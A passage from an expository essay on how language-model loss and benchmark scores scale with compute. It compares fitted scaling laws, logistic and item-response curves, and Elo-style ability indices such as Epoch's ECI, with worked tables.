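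Kaplan and colleagues give a reason to prefer the measures based on reducible loss. If someone added random tokens to every text, every model's total loss would rise by the same amount, although none of the models would have become worse at language. Reducible loss would not change, but the same improvement would be a smaller percentage of total loss because of the added noise. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that even a small decrease in reducible loss might be a significant improvement in quality.

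Nobody knows the exact value of the loss floor, E. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate has a standard error of 0.03, nearly two-thirds of the reducible loss in the table's last row. If E were 0.03 lower and nothing else changed, the reciprocal of the reducible loss at that scale would be 13 instead of 21. This reciprocal, the measure that makes scaling look best, is therefore also the hardest to estimate precisely for the largest models.

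### Ord's argument that scaling is poor

Each step of the argument in Ord's Forethought essay uses a different result. His example of exponential growth in compute is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. His figure for compute growing as the 20th power of accuracy comes from the 2020 scaling law, with accuracy defined as the reciprocal of loss. By that definition, the data needed grow as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th. His last step, that scaling is worse than polynomial, relies on the bend in DeepMind's 2022 curve.

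Unlike the other two results, the o1 result is the percentage of exam questions answered correctly. That percentage can't exceed 100 and doesn't necessarily track loss, so it doesn't show which curve loss follows. The arithmetic for the 2020 law is right, but the law has no minimum loss above zero and, as Kaplan and colleagues expected, can't hold indefinitely.

Under the corrected law, improving Ord's measure of accuracy by 1% takes 31% more compute at 10²¹ FLOP, but 16 times as much at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No amount of compute could improve it by 3% from there, because it is already 0.536 and can't exceed 1/E, or 0.55.

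But most of this comes from the irreducible loss, which is due to the unpredictability of text. Even a perfect predictor would be limited to an accuracy of 0.55, so the limit isn't evidence of an inefficient method. If we instead define accuracy as the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the compute needed grows as the 5.6th power of accuracy at every scale. This growth is polynomial, and the power is much lower than 20, though still well above 3, which Ord says practical algorithms rarely exceed. So the corrected law supports his claim that AI learns slowly from extra compute, but it supports the claim that scaling is worse than polynomial only if we include the irreducible loss when measuring accuracy.

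Ord doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. He thinks AI leaders found the scaling laws impressive because companies could still afford to raise spending thousands of times over, and the possible benefits were vast. He also points out that people learn to think without reading an internet's worth of text, so a method that scales much better may exist. Neither point depends on how we treat the floor.

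### Telling the curves apart

Suppose loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. After the first thousandfold increase, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale, a logarithm predicts a loss of 4.5, a power law predicts 4.24, and a power law with a floor of 1.8 predicts 4.05. A careful experiment can detect these differences. But after another millionfold increase, the predicted losses are 0 for the logarithm, 1.5 for the plain power law and 2.14 for the power law with a floor.

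Loss can't keep falling by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute, because it can't go below the unpredictability of the text. Measured by loss, returns must therefore eventually be worse than logarithmic. Experiments can show whether this has already begun and how quickly the gains shrink.

Loss appears to have begun departing from a logarithm long ago. Between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, which DeepMind's experiments covered, a logarithm drawn through the two ends of the corrected curve would miss its midpoint by 0.06, or 2.5%. That is about three times the typical error of DeepMind's formula on new runs within the range of its data. Over a narrow range near the frontier, the difference would be too small to notice. If loss fell from 2.0 to 1.9, a logarithm would put the midpoint at 1.9500 and a plain power law would put it at 1.9494.

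Power laws are the standard way to describe scaling results. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 summarised their results with one. This is limited evidence that power laws fit best, since only 28 of the papers described how they fitted the curve and only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. A better test is to fit several formulas to the same small training runs and check which one best predicts the results of larger ones.

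Videau and colleagues did this at Meta. They used Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs at up to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and sorted the runs into 14 groups, each with a similar number of tokens per parameter. They held back the eight most expensive runs in each group and predicted their losses from the rest. A power law in compute with a floor, fitted separately to each group, was off by 1.0% on average. DeepMind's formula, fitted to all groups at once, was off by 2.3%, and a nine-parameter formula that came with the Farseer data by 0.8%. Videau and colleagues' own formula did best, at 0.6%:

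L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

The extra exponent k lets size and data interact, so that scaling both together lowers loss by more than their separate effects would suggest. On another set of runs, which Meta trained itself, the new formula was off by 0.7% and DeepMind's formula was off by 5.2% for models that used about ten times as much compute as any others in the set.

The new formula also changes how fast returns diminish, because with the best split of compute, its reducible loss falls with exponent kκ instead of κ. The exponents in the table below follow from the published fits. The ratios of successive gains are comparable between datasets, but the loss floors are not.

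| Fit | Exponent for compute | Ratio of successive gains | Gain ten doublings later, relative to now | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.97 | 71% | None |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.155 | 0.90 | 34% | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 0.88 | 29% | 1.82 |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta's runs | 0.105 | 0.93 | 48% | 1.14 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.072 | 0.95 | 61% | 0.03 |

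All five ratios are below 1, so every fit has returns in loss that are worse than logarithmic. The fits disagree about how much worse because a flattening curve can be either close to its floor or declining slowly towards a much lower one. Gains shrink fastest in the fits with a high floor. On the Farseer data, DeepMind's formula put the floor at 0.45 and the new formula put it at 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't take the lower figure to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent.

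This also weakens the defence against Ord's last step. Some of the error in a fitted formula's irreducible term may come from slow learning that a much larger model would overcome. In that case, compute could reduce error further than the formula implies, but each reduction would take more compute.

Even a single formula can give very different predictions when fitted to the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and fitted DeepMind's formula to each in the usual way. They then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest run. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, or roughly four to seven doublings. Part of this spread arose because the usual search had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example,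 the estimates from two fits both within 1% of the best possible score still differed 75-fold.

These factors are so large partly because the curve is so flat that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Under the corrected law, a difference of 0.01 in loss at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about two doublings. The original and corrected versions of DeepMind's law, both based on the same experiments, agree to within about 0.01 at 10²¹ FLOP. At 5 × 10²⁶ they are 0.09 apart, and the predicted reduction in loss from the next doubling is 0.008 under the original and 0.0055 under the corrected version.

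### When data run short

All these compute-optimal curves assume that developers can get as much new text as they want. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the corrected law calls for a model with about 2.3 trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens of text. If no more text were available and developers spent all further compute on making the model bigger, the first doubling would still lower the loss by about 0.005, nearly as much as before. But each later doubling would yield only 79% of the previous doubling's gain, compared with 88% if data kept growing. After ten doublings, the gain per doubling would have fallen to 9% of its starting value, instead of 29%. The loss would level off at 1.84 instead of 1.82.

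Developers can also train on the same text several times. DeepMind's formula treats repeated tokens like new ones and doesn't account for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives a formula that accounts for both repetition and overfitting. It has separate terms for too few parameters, too little training and too little unique data for the model's size, and it keeps the loss between the floor and the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Under this formula, if the amount of unique data is fixed, models above a certain size do worse as they get bigger, however long they train, so compute alone can never bring the loss down to the true floor.

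They compared six formulas on nine sets of training runs, from language models to image classifiers and physics simulations. They tested the formulas twice on each set, once holding back the runs with the most compute and once holding back the runs with the most data. Their own formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. The table gives some of the errors for the runs with the most compute.

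| Training runs | DeepMind's formula | Bryant and Liu's formula |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2022 language models | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Farseer language models | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Language models with repeated data | 10% | 6% |
| Small language models on children's stories | 18% | 20% |
| Classifiers of handwritten digits | 39% | 14% |

Formulas that predict ordinary language-model runs to within a percent or two can be off by 10% or more when data are scarce. On the children's stories, an older formula designed for repeated data beat both, with an error of about 8%. Neither Bryant and Liu nor Videau and colleagues tested a plain logarithm.

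Scarce data can also raise the lowest loss achievable on a fixed budget. In an illustration with partly assumed numbers, Bryant and Liu raise the price of data a thousandfold relative to compute. The best plan for the budget then goes from about 3 passes over the data to 1,250. The last tenfold increase in price alone raises the loss from 2.30 to 2.66.

### Why loss might follow a power law

No theory yet predicts the measured exponents from first principles, but several arguments lead to power laws. One treats learning as filling in the gaps between known examples. If a text can vary along d independent features, halving the distance between known examples takes 2^d times as many examples. If error is proportional to that distance, it falls as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. Kaplan and colleagues mention this kind of explanation and suggest that the exponent is very roughly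 the inverse of the number of relevant features. Their exponent of 0.095 for data would correspond to about ten features.

Another argument starts from how unevenly patterns occur in language. A few grammatical rules and facts come up constantly, while many more come up rarely. Suppose that the nth most common pattern has a frequency proportional to n^(−1.35), and that a model learns the common ones first. The unlearned patterns then make up a share of the text proportional to n^(−0.35), where n is now the number of patterns learned. Learning twice as many patterns reduces the remaining error to 78% of its previous level, close to the effect of doubling the parameters under the corrected law.

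Hoffmann and colleagues based their formula on results from statistics and optimisation. In theory, the error from limited size falls as N^(−1/2) for simple two-layer networks, and standard training methods can reduce the error from limited data no faster than D^(−1/2). Both exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues measured were lower than one half. Dwyer (2026), in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, lists further attempts at a theoretical explanation, including a solvable statistical model in which performance depends jointly on parameters and data.

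In all of these explanations, each doubling of a resource removes a fixed share of the remaining error. If error fell logarithmically, each doubling would instead remove a fixed amount, however little error was left.

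## How lower prediction error becomes higher test scores

As a model's loss falls, it answers a larger percentage of test questions correctly, up to a maximum of 100%. A model that scores 40% and gains 5 points with every doubling of compute would reach that maximum after 12 doublings. If a score never falls as compute grows, its total future gains can't exceed its distance from 100%, so the gain per doubling must eventually shrink toward zero. Every percentage score is therefore worse than logarithmic in the long run, even for a system whose abilities grow without limit. Tests differ in how scores rise before then and in how many doublings pass before the gains start to shrink.

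### The logistic curve

For a set of equally hard tasks, the usual model is a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (C₅₀/C)^b).

Here p is the share of tasks that the model gets right, C₅₀ is the compute at which it gets half of them right, and b sets how steep the curve is. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (C/C₅₀)^b.

Every doubling of compute multiplies the odds by 2^b. In the example below, C₅₀ is 32 units of compute and b is 1, so the odds double each time.

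| Compute (units) | Odds | Score | Gain from the doubling (points) | Ratio to the previous gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 32 | 3.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 1 to 16 | 5.9% | 2.9 | – |
| 4 | 1 to 8 | 11.1% | 5.2 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 1 to 4 | 20.0% | 8.9 | 1.70 |
| 16 | 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 13.3 | 1.50 |
| 32 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 16.7 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 13.3 | 0.80 |
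| 256 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 | 0.67 |
| 512 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 1,024 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 2.9 | 0.55 |

The gains grow until the score reaches 50%, hold steady for one doubling and then shrink. Near the bottom, the score is roughly (C/C₅₀)^b, a power law with λ = b, which is linear in this example. Near the top, the failure rate is roughly (C₅₀/C)^b, so λ is −b and each doubling removes almost half of the remaining errors. Someone who tested only the models up to 16 units would therefore find returns better than logarithmic, while someone who tested only those from 64 units up would find them worse, even though the test and the kind of model are the same.

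The logistic curve also shows how a small drop in loss can go with a large rise in the success rate. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, three doublings of compute reduce the reducible loss by less than a third. If each doubling also doubles the odds of success, as in the table, a model that succeeded one time in five will succeed two times in three.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Real benchmarks contain tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Each task has its own C₅₀, so the benchmark score is the average of many logistic curves with different midpoints.

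Suppose the tasks are as steep as the ones in the table, but their midpoints are spread evenly over 20 doublings, so that the hardest need about a million times as much compute as the easiest. In the middle of that range, each doubling takes another twentieth of the tasks past their midpoints, and the score rises by about 5 points. The score goes from 16% to 84% over 14 doublings, each adding between 4.6 and 5.0 points, so it looks logarithmic over a more than 10,000-fold increase in compute. The gains then fall quickly, to 3.7 points for the doubling that takes the score to 92% and 1.3 points for the one that takes it to 98%.

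The straight stretch in this example comes from the mix of tasks. The score rises 5 points per doubling because the tasks' difficulties span 20 doublings. If they spanned 40, the same models would gain only 2.5 points per doubling. If half the tasks were easy and half were very hard, the score would stall near 50% before rising again, so a stall can come from a gap in the test's range of difficulties rather than a limit of the models.

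### From loss to scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to link loss with scores across many different models. It tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured each model's loss per character on text too recent for the models to have trained on. (The title refers to compression because a model that predicts text well can also compress it into fewer bits.) Average scores rose almost linearly as loss fell, rather than following an S-shaped curve, with a correlation of −0.93 between scores and loss and a typical deviation of 3.1 points from the line.

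Loss tracked test scores closely only when it was measured on text that matched the skill being tested. Loss on mathematics papers, for instance, tracked mathematics scores much more closely than loss on general web pages did. Huang and colleagues left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had apparently been trained on some of the test material.

If scores were linear in loss, returns would be worse than logarithmic from the start, because each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. Suppose each 0.1 reduction in loss is worth 10 points. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, raising compute from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP would then add 27 points. The next hundredfold increase would add 12, the one after that 5, and all further compute at most about 4.

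But the line can't hold over a wide range. It gives weak models scores below zero, and for strong models it may pass 100% or stop short of it, depending on the loss floor. Huang and colleagues studied only well-trained models that already had the abilities being tested, and they noticed that scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had begun to bunch together above 80%. Their result is consistent with the middle of an S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight over a short distance.

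Forecasters now usually allow for the bend by fitting two curves. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the standard method, which fits one curve from compute to loss, often the loss on the benchmark's own questions, and then another from loss to score. A single loss figure may leave out too much information to predict scores well. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts scores on 14 benchmarks with low error, but needs losses on more than 200 separate collections of text.

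### Predicting scores directly from compute

The two-step method also compounds the errors of both steps. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to compute. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 runs, and found that 12 benchmarks followed

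−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. Each doubling of compute shrinks −ln Q by a fixed percentage. The resulting curve is S-shaped but lopsided. It is steepest when Q is about 37%, so gains per doubling start to shrink well before the halfway mark, and the approach to 100% is long and slow.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the published fit gives the following scores. The largest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, so the last three rows are extrapolations.

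| Compute (FLOP) | Score on the fitted curve | Gain from the tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1% | – |
| 10²¹ | 16% | 15 |
| 10²² | 46% | 30 |
| 10²³ | 72% | 26 |
| 10²⁴ | 87% | 15 |
| 10²⁵ | 94% | 7 |

Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicting the scores of larger ones. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, while the two-step method, which first predicts loss, was off by 4.4 points with a straight line and 4.7 with a logistic curve. These predictions are good, but they cover a short range, since the largest run used only 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run, or less than three doublings. They also depend on the training text. When the team trained on general web text alone,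 the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics at any amount of compute tested.

Finished products go through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant and can change scores a great deal. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the scores developers can attain with a given amount of compute after post-training. They collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and fitted logistic curves in log compute that should lie above 98% of the models' scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems.

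Zhang and colleagues then checked the curves against models released in the following months. On average, the share of new models scoring below the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. A staircase of flat steps fitted the original models slightly better than the logistic curve did, and the later models only slightly worse. Both smooth curves they tried level off by construction, so their accuracy isn't independent evidence that scores were levelling off.

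The study gives stronger evidence that the curves shift over time. On four of the six benchmarks, the curve barely moved from one period to the next, but in mathematics it kept rising. By the fitted trend, the attainable mathematics score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this may reflect longer training, because the comparison fixes the number of parameters but not compute. Still, anyone who fits one curve to models from different years can easily mistake gains from better methods for gains from compute.

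### Shukla's forecast for MMLU-Pro

This problem affects Shukla's argument that scaling has hit a wall on MMLU-Pro. The models that anchor his curve, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵, come from different companies and generations, so their scores differ for reasons besides compute.

Shukla reports that the gain from a tenfold increase in compute falls as C^(−0.554), with a margin of error of only 0.004. He fitted this power law to the tail of his own curve, so the margin measures how closely one formula matches another, not how well the curve fits real models. He also tried several other families of curves and took their agreement at high compute as a sign that the result was robust, but all of them level off too.

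Test scores may not approach their ceiling at the same rate as loss approaches its floor, so the Chinchilla study's exponents don't have to apply to them. This is true of both the 0.34 that Shukla borrowed and the study's exponent for compute, 0.155. Krajewski and colleagues directly measured how fast scores on other tests approach their ceiling, and their fits imply twelve exponents between about 0.13 and 0.37. Shukla's 0.554 is higher than all of them, though their models were far smaller than the ones he discusses.

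The choice of rate makes a large difference. The table shows how the score rises if its gap to 100% closes at each of the three rates. It starts from 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP, the level on Shukla's curve, and assumes for simplicity that the score can eventually reach 100%.

| Exponent for the gap | Score at 10²⁶ FLOP | Score at 10²⁷ FLOP | Score at 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.554 | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
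| 0.34 | 95.4% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.155 | 93.0% | 95.1% | 96.6% |

The gains shrink fastest in the top row, where models also master the test soonest. When a test has a maximum score, gains can shrink quickly just because models already answer most of the questions correctly.

Shukla's curve reaches 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP and 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵, which is about a ninth of Grok 4's training compute. According to *MMLU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard from the AI testing company Vals AI, the best score on 1 September 2026 was 92.4%, by Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had scored 90.1%. Shukla was right that gains at the top would be small, but his curve looks too high if the leading models used at least as much compute as he thought 95% would take. This is only a rough test of his forecast, because companies often don't publish their compute, and he used scores reported by developers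 while Vals AI ran its own tests.

The gain of 2.3 points is larger than it looks. It raised the odds of a correct answer by a third, from 9.1 correct answers per wrong answer to 12.1. The same improvement in odds would take a model from 50% to 57%. If 5% of the questions had faulty answer keys, limiting a model that answered correctly to 95%, the avoidable errors would have fallen by nearly half, from 4.9% of the questions to 2.6%.

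The ceiling is hard to estimate from scores alone. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted a ceiling for each benchmark, they got 100% for seven benchmarks, 90% to 95% for three, and 78% and 51% for the other two. They thought the two lowest estimates were unlikely to be correct, because all the models used in the fit were still far from a perfect score. If the ceiling is known from checking the questions, a fit like Shukla's can estimate how many points are left on MMLU-Pro and roughly how much compute they would take. It can't show whether the models are approaching a limit of their own, because scores would level off whether the limit was in the test or in the models.

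### Whether test designers fix the curve

A broader objection to every curve in this section is that scores would rise from near the bottom and flatten near the top whether AI progress was speeding up or slowing down. Designers aim for tasks slightly beyond current models, because a test that models already pass or can't begin to solve attracts little interest. They also mix difficulties so that the test will last, and testers replace it once models master it.

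Researchers do replace tests that models have outgrown. Zhang and colleagues list MMLU-Pro among the tests built to leave room for improvement after models outgrew older ones, and Vals AI now marks MMLU-Pro as archived. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped three widely used tests from its combined index because top models had largely mastered them, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The leading model scored 51 on the new version of the index. When an index changes its tests this way, its scores can fall even as models improve.

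The objection defeats any argument that infers a slowdown in AI from a flattening score. It is weaker against using a logarithmic scale for compute. Designers decide where a test starts and ends, but they don't directly decide how many doublings of compute models need to get through it. In the logistic example, going from 10% to 90% takes 81 times as much compute, or a little over six doublings. A harder test with an equally steep curve takes the same number of doublings, starting from a larger amount of compute.

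If ability instead grew in proportion to compute, and each test covered the same range of ability, models that crossed the first test between 1 and 81 units of compute would cross the next between 81 and 161. That is about one doubling, and each later test would take even less. If successive tests instead keep taking similar numbers of doublings, that is evidence for a logarithmic relationship between ability and compute that the ceiling alone doesn't explain.

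This reply works only if the tests cover equal ranges of ability. A designer who expects faster progress can include a wider spread of difficulty, which would keep the number of doublings steady even if ability grew faster. Percentage scores on separate tests can't show whether the ranges are equal, because they don't measure how much harder one test is than another.

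## Ability scales without a ceiling

Two tests can share one scale if enough models have taken both. Chess ratings work in a similar way. Most players never meet, and nobody can say what percentage of chess a grandmaster has mastered, but chess federations can calculate a rating for each player because shared opponents link them all.

### Elo ratings

Chess uses the Elo system. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the odds that A beats B are

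P/(1 − P) = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400),

where P is A's chance of winning and a draw counts as half a win. Equal ratings mean even odds, a 100-point lead means odds of 1.78 to 1 (a 64% chance), and a 400-point lead means 10 to 1. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise, so the ratings drift towards values that fit the results.

This scale has no top. If a newcomer beats the world champion in ten of every eleven games, the newcomer's rating belongs 400 points above the champion's. Anyone who beats the newcomer just as often belongs another 400 points up. That second step would raise the win rate against the old champion only from 91% to 99%.

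The same results can also give each player a strength, equal to 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating. A's odds of beating B are A's strength divided by B's, so doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. A player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength.

Now suppose that a program's rating rises by s points with every tenfold increase in compute:

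R = R₀ + s log₁₀(C/C₀).

Putting this into the Elo formula gives the program's odds against a fixed opponent with rating R₀:

P/(1 − P) = (C/C₀)^(s/400).

The derivation also works backwards, because taking the logarithm of a power law gives a straight line in log C. Saying that ability rises with the logarithm of compute is therefore equivalent to saying that the odds of success rise as a power of compute. If a program gains 400 rating points with each tenfold increase in compute, its rating grows logarithmically with compute and its strength grows linearly.

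### Twice the compute in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how playing strength changes with compute in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The players were versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. Their ratings rose by about 500 Elo points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games.

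These two figures don't quite agree under the usual Elo formula. A two-thirds win rate with twice the compute means odds of 2 to 1, which corresponds to 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. A second fit in the paper's appendix gives 600.

| Reported result | Elo points per tenfold increase | Exponent on the odds | Win rate with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of games won | 400 | 1 | 67% |
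| Main estimate of the slope | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Second fit | 600 | 1.5 | 74% |

On any of these figures, returns are logarithmic in rating and at least linear in strength.

A simple model gives the two-thirds figure exactly. Suppose each player generates random strategies in proportion to its compute and plays the best one. A player with twice the compute has the best strategy overall two-thirds of the time, so its odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' compute. But if strategy quality follows a bell curve, the quality of a player's best strategy grows only with the square root of the logarithm of compute, as in the earlier example of keeping the best of many answers. So in this one contest, returns to compute are worse than logarithmic in quality of play, logarithmic in Elo rating and linear in strength.

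Other games show the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, two games about lining up pieces. Ratings again rose with the logarithm of compute when the network was the best size for the compute budget, and the slopes for the two games were similar. In Hex, a larger board means weaker play for the same compute, but according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the gain in rating per tenfold increase in compute stays the same.

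Elo has no maximum, but the line still stops rising in Hex because the game has a perfect strategy. Once a program plays perfectly, more compute can't raise its rating.

### From games to benchmarks

Item response theory, which came out of educational testing, treats each question as an opponent. If a student has ability θ and a question has difficulty D, the odds of a correct answer are

P/(1 − P) = e^(α(θ − D)).

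The slope α determines how sharply the odds respond to ability. If every question has the same slope, this is the Elo formula in different units.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this formula to AI models. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that random guessing earns zero. The index then treats each benchmark as one large question and a model's score on it as the chance of success. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, reports that when a model has several results on a benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, the index uses the highest. ECI therefore also reflects some of the compute that models use while answering, which training compute excludes.

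Epoch AI's *Methodology* page describes a fit that estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using the values that best explain all the scores. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its ability. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The fit doesn't use dates or compute, so a relationship between ECI and compute would be a finding rather than an assumption.

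The effect of one ECI point on a model's score depends on the benchmark. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it takes about 13. The odds of success double every 8.7 points on WeirdML and every 3.3 on ARC-AGI. Slopes differ partly because, as the LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* explains, the questions on some tests span a wider range of difficulty than those on others.

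If ECI rises by g points per doubling of compute, the odds of success on a benchmark with slope α are proportional to compute raised to the power αg/ln 2. This allows a comparison with Hex.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the index says that it has no maximum and that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless, because they depend on the choice of scale. GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 46% (2.65 to 1.81) in the units of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, but by 15% on the current scale.

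### ECI points per doubling within a family

Measuring the effect of compute alone on ECI requires models that differ in little else. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, built with the same methods and roughly the same text. Epoch AI's published table of scores doesn't list training compute, so the calculation below assumes that every model in a family was trained on the same amount of text, which makes compute proportional to the number of parameters. It takes the parameter counts from the models' names.

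| Family | Change in parameters | Doublings | ECI gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 to 70 billion | 3.1 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| | 70 to 405 billion | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (Alibaba) | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 1.6 | 15.1 | 9.5 |
| | 1.5 to 3 billion | 1.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| | 3 to 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| | 7 to 14 billion | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| | 14 to 32 billion | 1.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

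The gains shrink in both families. Each doubling of compute brings about 74% of the gain of the one before in Llama 3.1, and about 76% in Qwen2.5-Coder, or 83% without the smallest model. Taken at face value, these figures mean that returns are worse than logarithmic even on a scale with no ceiling. On ARC-AGI, the Llama figures imply that each doubling multiplied the odds of success by almost 2 between the small and medium models, but by only 1.3 between the medium and large ones. The average exponent on the odds is about 0.7 for ARC-AGI and 0.3 for WeirdML, both below the lowest figure for Hex.

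The scores are too uncertain to prove this. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the smallest Llama model runs from 104 to 121. Scores of 118, 124 and 129 would fit within all three models' intervals and give almost equal gains per doubling, at 1.9 and 2.0 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a straight line rising 4.5 points per doubling, from 94 to 121, passes through all six intervals. Single steps can also be noisy. In the older Llama 2 family, the 34-billion-parameter model scores a point lower than the 13-billion one, and the 70-billion model then scores nine points higher.

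Comparing whole model families also hints that gains shrink. Between its smallest and largest models, the original LLaMA gained 4.3 points per doubling of compute, Llama 2 gained 4.6, and the more capable Llama 3.1 gained 2.4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found the lowest slope for Llama 3.1, at 0.12 of its units for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the older families. Its researchers were suspicious of the low figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They averaged the three slopes and assumed that ability is linear in log compute.

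Part of the shrinkage could come from the fixed training set, since gains fall faster when only the parameters grow. As a rough estimate from the corrected Chinchilla law, if all three Llama 3.1 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, minus the log of the reducible loss would rise by 0.19 per doubling in the first step and 0.16 in the second, so the increase per doubling would shrink by 17%. The ECI gain per doubling fell by 57%, so unless the law is badly wrong at this scale, the fixed training set explains only part of the drop.

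Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also distorts the comparison. A distilled model scores higher than its own training compute would justify because it also benefits from the compute used to train the larger model. If the smallest models in a family get the most help, the first step up in size looks less valuable than it is, and the true gains shrink even faster than the table suggests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore leaves distilled models out of its main estimate. As far as its researchers knew, the smaller Llama 3.1 models were not distilled.

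Qwen2.5-Coder has a further problem because it specialises in programming. Epoch AI warns that specialised models can score low on the index despite being very good in their own field. The family's shrinking gains may partly reflect how much general knowledge a coding model picks up as it grows.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduced many benchmark scores to a few underlying abilities and found that these also rose linearly with log compute. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. But in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the main ability this method extracts is largely a stand-in for model size. If so, its close fit with compute is less surprising.

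### Fifty IQ points per tenfold increase

The LessWrong post values a tenfold increase in effective compute at about 50 IQ points by matching AI progress on benchmarks to human performance on IQ questions. AI models typically take about a year to go from under 10% to over 90% on a benchmark, and the post estimates that effective compute grows roughly tenfold in that time. People's chance of answering a given IQ question correctly also follows a logistic curve, rising from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points on average.

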